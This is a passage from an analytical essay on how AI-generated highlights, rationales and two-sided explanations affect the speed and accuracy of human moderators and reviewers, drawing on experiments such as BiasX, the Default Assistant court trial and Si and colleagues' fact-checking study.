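| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Patterns chosen without regard to the earlier label | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| A bare AI prediction | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| A pattern the label had missed, with an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

The help in the last row raised accuracy by 11 points, while a prediction alone did not change it. People seem to have needed a reason to change their minds. The benefit varied a lot from person to person. If the variation follows a bell curve, about one person in six gained nothing or did worse.

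The low scores are puzzling, though. The earlier label was right about 85% of the time in the test data as a whole, so people who copied it should have scored higher than every group in the table. Either the experiment included an unusual number of conversations with wrong labels, or people rejected many correct ones. In both cases, the 11-point gain shows how much the help can do for people who are otherwise guessing, and a competent moderator has less to gain. Some of the improvement may also come from the excerpt, since nobody saw the explanation without it.

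Guo and colleagues didn't report decision times either. At the rate of extra time per additional correct decision in *BiasX*, an 11-point gain would justify about 9 to 12 extra seconds per conversation. A label, an excerpt and one sentence probably take less time than that to read, but the results for the names of targeted groups showed that reading may be the smaller part of the delay.

### When a rationale is worth the time

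The rationales that improved accuracy gave people something they had missed and could check against the text. A worker who read that the Alabama post was about incest could reread the post and see that it was. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, a rationale might be that a student would fail because they studied too little, but nothing in the table could confirm this, so people could only decide whether it sounded right.

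For posts like the Alabama joke, a good rationale should make moderators more accurate but not faster. The workers in *BiasX* took about ten seconds to decide without help, so they can't have looked up much, and there was little time to save. A rationale could save time if the moderator would otherwise search for the meaning of a slur or read a long thread, but none of these experiments tested that.

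A rationale probably won't improve speed or accuracy when the post is easy to judge, when the rationale only restates the verdict, or when the reviewer can't check it. All of these experiments used crowdworkers or other members of the public, and professional moderators may find that many rationales only restate the obvious. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) reports that rationales tend to be more useful when they are concise and contain something new.

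For the Harker post, that means leaving out the comparison with rats and writing only "'Somebody had to say it' endorses the comparison." The moderator can check this sentence against the post in a second or two.

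## Showing a written reason beside highlighted evidence

The Harker post was flagged with a short reason, "'Somebody had to say it' endorses the comparison," which is easy to check because the post is only two sentences long. In a long thread or a court filing, a moderator would have to search for the quoted words. Highlighting them can save that search, while the written reason explains why they matter.

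Highlights alone have mostly saved time, and written reasons alone have sometimes improved accuracy, so showing them together could make reviewers both faster and more accurate. It could also make a wrong flag more convincing, because a reason with evidence attached looks as if somebody has checked it. In the experiments so far, people shown both have decided faster. Whether their accuracy also improved seems to depend mostly on how often the machine was right.

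### Short notes inside a highlighted passage

A highlighted sentence can be hard to understand on its own because words like "she" or "the goddess" refer to something earlier in the text. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) trained a model to add short notes in square brackets that supply what is missing. One passage tells the myth of Eshmun, and the question is who revived him. The highlighted sentence begins "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun", so the reader doesn't have to look back to learn which goddess it was.

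Eisenstein and colleagues then asked people to judge whether a system's answers to 470 such questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some raters saw only the passage, some also saw the highlight, and some saw the highlight with notes. The raters worked through the questions in sets of five.

| What raters saw | Time for five questions | Odds of a correct judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
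| Passage only | 322 s (median) | |
| Highlight | 21.2 s faster | 27% higher |
| Highlight with notes | 36.2 s faster | 17% higher |

The highlight saved about 4 seconds per question, out of roughly 64, and the highlight with notes saved about 7. Eisenstein and colleagues report the effect on accuracy only as a change in odds. If raters were right 80% of the time without help, accuracy would rise to about 84% with the highlight and 82% with the highlight and notes. All four improvements in speed and accuracy over the plain passage are statistically significant, so hurrying can't explain the time saved.

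The added effect of the notes is much less clear. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the notes saved another three seconds per question and led to about one more error per hundred questions. The time saved would offset the extra errors if one error were as bad as losing a little over four minutes. But neither difference is significant (p ≈ 0.13 for both), so the notes may have made no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues also don't report separate effects for right and wrong answers, so the highlights could have made raters more willing to accept any answer, with the gain on right answers outweighing the loss on wrong ones.

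Explaining what a word refers to isn't quite the same as explaining why a passage matters, but a moderator can learn both from these notes. A screen that showed "Somebody had to say it [that Norlanders are rats]" would make the endorsement hard to miss, with only four added words.

### Highlights and summaries in legal complaints

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 American law students read three legal complaints (the documents in which plaintiffs set out their case) and answer questions about them. Some students got AI-generated highlights, some got a one-sentence AI summary, some got both, and some got neither.

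Students without help took an average of 1,338 seconds, or about 22 minutes, over the three complaints. Those with highlights took 941 seconds, 30% less. Summaries alone made no measurable difference. Students with both were slower than those with only highlights, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that the summary slowed them down.

Accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as statistically equivalent. Their equivalence test is lenient because it only rules out differences of at least half a standard deviation, or about seven percentage points here. With only about 50 students in each group, the highlights could have lowered accuracy by three or four points without the study detecting it.

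The summaries had little chance to help, so the results don't show that written text is useless beside a good highlight. According to one summary, the defendants had broken a company's operating agreement by taking out a mortgage and admitting new members. The questions were about details, such as the state in which a company had an address. A correct summary of the case doesn't include that detail or show where to find it. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about reasons written for the decision at hand. It also can't show what happens when the text is wrong, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had judged fit to publish.

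It is not entirely clear why the highlights helped. They came from attention weights, which estimate how strongly each word influenced the model as it wrote the summary and weren't designed for readers. Nielsen and colleagues found some evidence against the simplest explanation, that the highlights contained the answers. In a parallel study with the same students, readers with and without highlights divided their time between the sections of a complaint in the same proportions. Carton and colleagues had suspected that people neglect unmarked text, but that doesn't seem to have happened, at least in these documents.

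The same highlights also saved time when people were checking the summary itself. In an earlier experiment by Norkute, one of Nielsen's co-authors, two specialist editors reviewed AI summaries of complaints before publication. The attention highlights cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. Highlighting every word of the complaint that also appeared in the summary saved no time. Two editors is a very small sample, and the experiment didn't measure the quality of their work. The contrast is still suggestive, because editors need to know whether the complaint supports what the summary says, and a matching word shows only that it appears in both.

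### Checking court cases against quoted evidence

The best evidence that a written reason and its evidence can improve both speed and accuracy comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. If people sued over a debt don't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. The court must then check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, although the average file has about 55 pages. In the paper's audit of 188 cases that the court had granted, 4% had defects serious enough that the creditor should not have won.

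Worledge and colleagues built a tool called the Default Assistant. For each requirement, a language model picks out relevant quotations and tables from the file. Ordinary software then searches the original documents for each one and discards any it can't find. The model uses what remains to write a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") and a brief explanation. For example, the explanation might give the date of the debtor's last payment, and below it the screen would show the sentence from page 2 of the complaint that contains the date. The reviewer can open that page with the sentence highlighted.

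Worledge and colleagues tested the tool with 66 law students, who each received 80 minutes of training and then had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Students with the Default Assistant spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 6.0%.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because defects were rare. Only 89 of each group's 1,428 decisions were about a requirement that the case failed to meet, so a student who approved everything without reading it would have made just 89 errors. The published rates for each requirement imply the following totals.

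| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Sound items rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| All errors | 167 | 91 |

Students with the assistant were no more accurate than someone who approved everything, but they were far more useful because they found 75 of the 89 defects. They were also faster and made fewer errors of both kinds than students without it, so the assistant did more than make them hurry or change how suspicious they were.

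About nine tenths of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound items. The court may have little to gain from this, because in a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, it had rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues studied, even though six had defects that should have stopped the judgment. If court staff rarely reject anything, the assistant can help them mainly by pointing out defects they would have missed. The trial gives much less evidence about that, since the groups differed by only eight defects.

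### Where the court assistant helped least

The benefit varied a good deal between requirements.

| Requirement | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of everyone who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
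| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Students saved the most time when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a particular fact. The savings were not statistically significant for two requirements, proof of agreement and the record of owners. Proof of agreement is usually in one predictable place, so a quotation saves little searching. With the record of owners, a student who has found all the documents must still work out whether the chain of owners is complete. This pattern fits the checking model, in which help is most valuable when it makes errors faster to find.

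The last row shows little change in total errors but a large change in the kind of error. This requirement stops creditors from requesting more than they asked for in the original complaint. Without the assistant, students missed 7 of the 18 excessive requests. With it, they missed one. They also wrongly rejected 18 proper requests instead of 13, so total errors fell only from 20 to 19. A missed excess can cost a debtor money, while a wrongful rejection may mean some paperwork for the creditor. A court that cared more about the debtor's loss could reasonably count this as a success for the assistant, though with only 18 excessive requests the figures are rough.

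The Default Assistant was right about 93% of the time and made roughly 100 wrong recommendations. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these mistakes but over-relied on the assistant somewhat for nearly every requirement, sometimes accepting a mistake on a case that students without the assistant got right.

Students also made errors by rejecting correct recommendations. If they caught more than half of the wrong recommendations, the ones they missed can account for at most about 55 of their 91 errors. In the other 35 or more, they must have overruled a correct recommendation. Making them more sceptical of every recommendation might therefore have prevented some errors and caused others.

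The trial can't show how much the quoted evidence contributed, because every student with the assistant saw the recommendation, explanation and evidence together. The assistant alone was 93% accurate and students without it were 88% accurate, so a bare recommendation might have produced much of the same gain. Students who used the assistant were about one percentage point more accurate than it was alone, but Worledge and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant. A third group given only the recommendation would have shown whether people used the evidence to catch mistakes or were mostly following good advice.

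*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports a much larger time saving from a pilot study in which three experts decided whether scientific articles met the criteria for a literature review. The average time per article fell from 20 minutes to under one when the experts were given highlighted passages and a written reason for each. Their decisions agreed with the software's 91% of the time, but that doesn't show the decisions were correct, and nobody can read a whole article in a minute. The result is equally consistent with the software giving excellent help and with the experts accepting its decisions without checking them.

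### When genuine evidence supports a wrong answer

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, highlights made students faster but also more likely to accept wrong AI answers. All the students could read the AI's written reasoning, so the experiment shows the effect of adding highlights to a written reason.

The highlights raised accuracy by 5.66 points on right answers and lowered it by 17.38 points on wrong ones. If the machine is right a share p of the time, the overall change in accuracy is

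5.66p − 17.38(1 − p).

The change in accuracy is zero when p, the share of cases the machine gets right, is 17.38 ÷ (5.66 + 17.38), or about 75.4%. The gain is small just above that rate. If p were 80%, accuracy would rise by only one point.

This calculation makes the court trial seem less contradictory. For a machine that is right 93% of the time, as the Default Assistant was, it gives a gain of about four points, not far from the 5.3 that Worledge and colleagues measured. The comparison is loose, because the unaided law students saw no AI output, while Nguyen's students without highlights still saw an answer and its reasoning. But it suggests that the same kind of screen could look very helpful in one queue and harmful in another just because the machine's error rate differs.

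The 75% figure is approximate, partly because of how Nguyen and colleagues scored students who ran out of time. If a student hadn't answered after two minutes, they recorded that the student had judged the AI's answer "incorrect". A timeout therefore counted as a success when the AI was wrong and as a failure when it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably timed out more often. This would exaggerate both how much highlights hurt accuracy on wrong answers and how much they helped on right ones. It isn't possible to say by how much without knowing how many students ran out of time.

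The wrong answers that students accepted help explain the problem. One question asked how many field goals an American football player had kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned kicks from 46, 19 and 37 yards, but the AI had highlighted only the first two and answered "2". The highlighted text was true and relevant, but it left out the kick that proved the answer wrong. In another case, the AI had highlighted the right facts about a fog bank, then multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097, a mistake that no highlighting of the question could have exposed.

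In the same way, highlighting "Old Harker says" as evidence would make it harder for a moderator to reject the mistaken rationale that the Harker post only reports someone else's words. The highlighted words are in the post and support the rationale, so a moderator who checked only them would find nothing wrong.

Evidence can also support only part of a claim. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives an example in which an AI summary of a witness's testimony states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines confirm the amount but not that the policy was for life insurance. A lawyer who followed the citation would see "$10 million" and might well check no further. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype in which a second model rates whether each citation is accurate and whether it is sufficient. It rates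 this one as accurate but insufficient. They have not reported testing whether these ratings help lawyers, and the second model can also make mistakes.

Software that only checks whether a quotation appears in the file, as the Default Assistant does, can catch invented quotations but not misleadingly selected ones. A platform could also ask the model for the strongest quotation against its conclusion. That would be a step towards a two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for several possible decisions and recommends none.

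### What people ask for

People who compare highlights and written reasons tend to prefer the reasons, and some ask for both. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people two explanations of why software had classified product reviews as fake or genuine. One highlighted individual words, and the other was a short list of reasons. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (reasons much better), average ratings ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction.

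Some participants found the written reasons too long or repetitive, and several suggested combining a shorter text with a few well-chosen highlights. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights" explaining why they were relevant. Eisenstein and colleagues had tested something similar, but their notes mostly explained what the words referred to.

Naveed and colleagues measured neither accuracy nor decision time, so their experiment doesn't show that written reasons help people spot fake reviews. The six ratings may have measured little more than a general liking for one explanation, because scores for satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99 and most of the other scores were nearly as closely related. The written reasons also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers used interviews about how people recognise fake reviews to instruct the model that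 wrote them, and told it to make the explanation "convincing" and "trustworthy".

A written explanation can be convincing but poorly reasoned. In one toy review from the experiment, the buyer says they got the toy for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. According to the written explanation, this is a contradiction that makes the story unbelievable. But a parent with two children could easily buy the same toy twice. A reader who sees only the word "contradiction" may accept it, but highlighting both phrases gives the reader a fair chance of noticing that they are compatible.

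Reviewers' preferences are a poor substitute for measuring their errors. In *BiasX*, one couldn't tell from workers' own reports which rationales had improved accuracy. Preferences still matter, because reviewers may ignore help they dislike.

### Pointing to the evidence or replacing it

A written reason can help people check the evidence or make them less likely to check it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested both possibilities by asking people to check details that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. For example, one article described a study that used motion-activated cameras, but the wrong answer was that the researchers had used drones with thermal cameras.

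One group of participants saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. People were faster with either the paragraphs or the explanation than with the full article. They judged the answers about as accurately with the paragraphs as with the article, but with the explanation they accepted more answers and missed more errors.

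A simple search retrieved the paragraphs using the words of the AI's answer, whether or not the answer was right. Even so, a paragraph about motion-activated cameras can expose a false claim about drones. An explanation can defend the false claim, and in this experiment the explanations usually did, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify every answer. Sometimes the model wrote that the answer was wrong despite this instruction. Explanations from a model asked for an impartial assessment might have done less harm. But a platform gives much the same instruction when it flags a post and then asks a model to explain why the post breaks the rule.

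Irons and colleagues found preliminary signs that people relied too much on explanations, particularly when the answers were complex, such as a study's main finding. They suggest that for such answers, the full article may be better than three paragraphs. Similarly, when a post's meaning depends on a whole conversation, a few extracts can leave out a reply that changes how the post should be read.

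People given both an explanation and the evidence may not read both. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers considered factual claims that an AI had judged true or false. Everyone could click to reveal two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and some people also saw a written explanation. With or without an explanation, people overwhelmingly said the documents were their most useful information. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

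That is efficient if people can recognise a bad explanation without looking at the evidence, but often they can't. In the football example, they can't tell from the explanation alone that a kick is missing. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. The people most likely to accept a mistake may therefore be the least likely to check the evidence that would reveal it.

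Time pressure probably matters too. Warren and colleagues set no time limit in their first trial sessions, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. They then allowed five minutes per claim and asked people whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true. Moderators with a daily quota have far less than five minutes per item, so they have more reason to settle for the explanation.

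Links make it even easier to skip the evidence. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI's answers came with links to sources, and people opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. The author's later reply in the Harker thread, "He's right and you know it," is short enough to show directly below the reason, where a moderator would read it without having to decide whether to click a link.

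## Keeping reviewers accurate when the machine is wrong

A moderator who relies only on the machine's explanation saves time on every item, including those the machine gets wrong. Average speed and accuracy can hide the resulting mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge factual claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some workers could read ten Wikipedia paragraphs, while others read a short explanation, with a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs.

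On average, the explanations helped more than the paragraphs did. People who read the explanations were right 74% of the time and took 1.01 minutes per claim, while people who read the paragraphs were right 73% and took 2.53 minutes. The results differ when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
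| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

As with highlights, the overall result depends on how often the machine is right. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, which favored the explanations. If it had judged half of them correctly and the figures in each column had stayed the same, people would have scored 61% with explanations and 66.5% with paragraphs.

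Overall accuracy can hide whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, but accuracy on wrong flags does not. If 90% of flags are right, as in the Snapchat experiment, a reviewer who accepts them all without reading the posts is 90% accurate. A second reviewer, who reads every post and correctly judges 92% of the right flags and 70% of the wrong ones, is much slower and has an overall accuracy of 89.8%. The first reviewer does better on both speed and overall accuracy but catches none of the wrong flags, while the second catches 70% of them.

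The two accuracy figures should also be compared with those of unaided people on the same claims. With explanations, people were 52 points more accurate when the explanation was right than when it was wrong. People who saw only the claims had a 12-point gap between the same two groups of claims, because those ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people. Compared with no help, right explanations raised accuracy by 26 points and wrong ones lowered it by 14. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, so decision times could not be used to spot the wrong explanations.

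Counting how often people agree with the machine doesn't help much either. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied how people screen entries to an innovation contest. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts judged 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw a recommendation with its reasons. The technology consultancy Okoone, summarizing the results, reports that agreement with the AI was about 75% in both groups that saw recommendations and 54% among people who worked alone. It also reports that the reasons made people reject more of the good proposals, an effect that the agreement rates didn't reveal.

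### Why people accept wrong answers

People may over-rely on AI because checking its answers often isn't worth the effort to them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a correct answer. If so, over-reliance should fall when checking gets easier or when people have more to gain from a correct answer.

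Researchers tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

When people saw no route, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no difference in mazes of either size, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where following a route is far easier than finding one. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because it is tedious to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent.

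In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. A review screen probably couldn't do the same, because software that could detect where its answer was wrong could withdraw the answer instead.

The account resembles Lijo's model of checking time, except that a moderator, unlike Lijo's reviewer, doesn't bear the full consequences of an error. If the Harker post stays up, the Norlanders suffer, and the moderator may never hear about it. But checking takes time the moderator needs to meet a quota. A moderator who accepts too many flags may therefore be responding sensibly to the job's incentives, in which case a reminder to be careful will do little.

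### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, a sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighting praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is favourable, because the critic may later call the film terrible. An accurate account of how the machine reached its answer doesn't help unless it also shows whether the answer is right.

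Fok and Weld collected 29 experimental results. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain, including the toxicity experiment by Carton and colleagues. In the remaining three, people also gained when given only a recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing.

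The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so they may have judged an explanation checkable because it had worked. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues made checking easier or harder and then measured the effect.

An explanation can also make only one of the possible answers easy to check. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Similarly, under a rule with no exceptions, highlighted words can be enough to confirm a correct flag but not to reject a wrong one. If the words are harmless, the moderator still has to read the rest of the post, which could break the rule. Highlights may therefore save less time on wrong flags than on right ones.

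Fok and Weld also point out that accepting a wrong answer isn't always bad judgment. Someone who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to a machine that is right 99.999% of the time, even though this will occasionally lead to an error. A platform therefore shouldn't try to eliminate over-reliance regardless of the trade-offs.

They suggest a harder version of the maze task, in which people must say which of three exits is closest. They predict that highlighting the route to one exit wouldn't help much, because people would still have to find the other two routes, but that highlighting all three would. Deciding which rule a post breaks also requires comparing options, and a reason for choosing one rule gives reviewers little information about the others.

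### Arguments for several decisions

A two-sided explanation supplies the missing comparison. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested one on people reporting illegal posts. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users make such reports, which must give reasons. The 450 participants were members of the public in Germany and were not required to be moderators or know any law.

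Each participant saw a feed of 12 invented posts, two of them illegal, and had to match the illegal ones to a provision of German criminal law. A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

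| | One suggestion with a reason | Two-sided explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

When the AI was wrong, people resisted its mistake far more often with the two-sided screen than with the screen that recommended the wrong provision. The 28-point advantage is large and statistically significant. It is more impressive because the two-sided screen gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments, while the alternatives often had weak ones or only placeholders.

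Single suggestions did the most harm when they were nearly right, such as "incitement to crime" for a post that incited hatred. In those cases, the two-sided explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 11. The published estimates imply a factor of about 4 for suggestions that were too broad. They imply no advantage for irrelevant ones, such as "forging data", probably because most people could see that those were absurd.

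When the AI was right, the two-sided explanation was 4.7 points less accurate. The difference isn't significant (p = .19), but Sekwenz and colleagues also couldn't show that the two designs were equivalent to within five points. Let p be the share of cases the machine gets right. Taking the figures at face value, the two-sided design is more accurate overall when

82.0p + 74.0(1 − p) > 86.7p + 46.0(1 − p).

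This simplifies to 28.0(1 − p) > 4.7p, so the two-sided design is better if the machine is right less than about 86% of the time. The same kind of calculation put the threshold for highlights at about 75%.

The 86% threshold is uncertain mainly because the estimated loss of 4.7 points is uncertain. If the true loss were 13 points, about the largest consistent with the data, the threshold would drop to 68%. If there were no loss, the two-sided design would be more accurate for any machine that ever makes mistakes. The threshold also depends on the kind of errors the machine typically makes. The two-sided design would have more opportunity to help with a classifier that mostly confuses neighbouring rules than with one that makes wild mistakes.

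### What the extra time buys

Reviewers took a median of 32 seconds (16%) longer with the two-sided explanation when the AI was right. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, with p = .0498 in a one-sided test and .064 in another analysis. If the delay is real and is the same when the AI is wrong, the break-even error costs are as follows.

| Machine is right | Accuracy, one suggestion | Accuracy, two-sided | Extra time per error prevented |
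| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 66.3% | 78.0% | 5 minutes |
| 65% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 78.5% | 80.4% | 29 minutes |
| 95% | 84.6% | 81.6% | none prevented |

Most platforms would probably accept eight minutes per error in the first section's invented queue, where 65% of flags are correct. But for a tool like the court assistant, which was right about 93% of the time, the two-sided design would be slower and slightly less accurate.

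The delay would be a bigger problem for moderators. Snapchat's moderators took about 18 seconds per post, so an extra 32 seconds would nearly triple their decision time. A platform would have to keep the arguments very short. For the Harker post, the screen might show "For removal: 'Somebody had to say it' endorses the comparison" and "Against removal: the comparison is Old Harker's, and users may quote to report." Reading the second argument takes about four seconds, and a moderator who looks back at the post can see that the argument doesn't account for the last sentence.

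A bigger obstacle to applying these results to a review queue is that the experiment can't show whether two-sided explanations prevent wrongful removals. Sekwenz and colleagues measured whether people chose the right law for posts that were all illegal, and they excluded people who reported harmless posts. They also compared accuracy only between the two groups with AI help, so we don't know whether either group did better than people with none.

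### What the arguments did not improve

Reading both sides didn't help people write better reasons. Two graders scored the reasons on coverage of the legal elements, how proportionate and deep the reasoning was, and overall quality. No group, including the one without AI, scored reliably better than another. The form prompted everyone for the elements of the offence and for evidence, which may have evened out the scores. A platform that receives these reports would get more accurate labels, but the reasons given for them would be of similar quality.

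Sekwenz and colleagues also hoped that two-sided explanations would make people less severe when the AI's suggestion was too broad. But 44 of the 48 people given the two-sided explanation (91.7%) chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 44 of the 54 given one suggestion (81.5%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. The paper calls the severe choices over-removal, but the posts were illegal and removing them would often have been right.

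The last test concerned irrelevant suggestions. Sekwenz and colleagues counted people as misrouting a report if they didn't mark it as out of scope. That included 100% of people with two-sided explanations and 95.5% of the others. But somebody who ignored the bad suggestion and chose the correct law would apparently count as misrouting too. Because almost everyone was counted as misrouting, Sekwenz and colleagues also couldn't compare the designs.

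### When the machine argues both sides equally well

Si and colleagues' results are less favourable to two-sided explanations. Showing people arguments for and against each claim raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. At those rates, two-sided explanations raise overall accuracy only if the machine is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so they would lower overall accuracy by about six points.

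The contrast with the 86% threshold may come from how the researchers produced the arguments. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make a case for each verdict, and it sometimes invented facts to do so. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third in its argument in favour and put him fifth in its argument against. A reader who knows nothing about baseball can't choose between them. In the reporting experiment, the weak arguments for some provisions gave people a hint about which one the machine favoured, which is useful when the machine is right.

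People shown ChatGPT's arguments for both sides used rough methods to choose between them. Si and colleagues found that 41.8% of the reasons people gave for their decisions were based on which argument seemed stronger. Another 26.9% were based on both arguments supporting the same answer, which happened when ChatGPT failed to defend the false side. A model that argues better would remove that clue, so two-sided explanations could become less helpful as models improve.

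### Evidence without a verdict

Another remedy is to show people the evidence the machine found but not its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built software that checks sentences from a chatbot's answers. It searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could then choose which of these parts to show people.

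The software was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than unaided people. These 280 sentences are a good model of a review queue after software has handled the easy cases. Jain and colleagues gave nine groups different kinds of help and a tenth group none.

Without help, people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the software got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Search results with selected quotations raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%. The second increase isn't significant, but at least the evidence didn't mislead people. Adding the software's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the software was right. But overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that people correctly judged about 45% of the sentences the software got wrong, despite several on-screen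 warnings that the material could be misleading.

By these figures, reviewers are more accurate with evidence alone than with evidence, reasoning and a verdict if the machine is right less than about 74% of the time. For Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs, the threshold is about 70%.

It is unclear how well evidence alone works. It was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). If no kind of help had any effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that extreme would still be almost one in five. When Jain and colleagues later repeated the comparison with more practised people, evidence alone made no significant difference. They attributed this to practice, since unaided accuracy had risen to 74.1%, but the first result may also have been partly luck. In the later test, the full output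 with its confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%, so experienced moderators with a hard queue might be better off without it.

Evidence also takes time to read. All nine kinds of help slowed people down, and search results alone slowed them down most. In a follow-up, people with evidence reviewed 14.8 sentences an hour, or about four minutes each. Reading the Wikipedia paragraphs instead of ChatGPT's explanations would have taken an extra 28 minutes for each error prevented, even if the explanations had been right only half the time.

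Moderators would have less to read, because the evidence for most flags is in the post or nearby in the thread. But hiding the machine's verdict from them is harder, because they know that posts are in the queue because the machine flagged them. The platform could mix in posts that the machine didn't flag, but moderators would then have to review those too.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful, by offering to double the hourly pay of anyone who was at least 80% accurate. Among people without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the software got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. It didn't reduce over-reliance among people who saw the software's reasoning and verdict. The cost–benefit account doesn't easily explain this lack of improvement, because it predicts that higher stakes lead to more checking. Perhaps 80% seemed out of reach on such hard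 sentences, or checking was still too much work. But explanations like these can make the account fit nearly any result, unless researchers measure the effort of checking beforehand, as the maze experiments in effect did.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The most direct way to stop people from relying too much on the machine is to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such designs cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. For example, a screen can withhold the advice until the reviewer has made an initial decision, or make the reviewer wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations did.

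People liked forcing less, though, and performed best with the designs they trusted and preferred least, which is another reason not to choose a screen by asking moderators. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing made people accept less of the AI's correct advice as well, which would cancel some or all of the gain when the machine is usually right.

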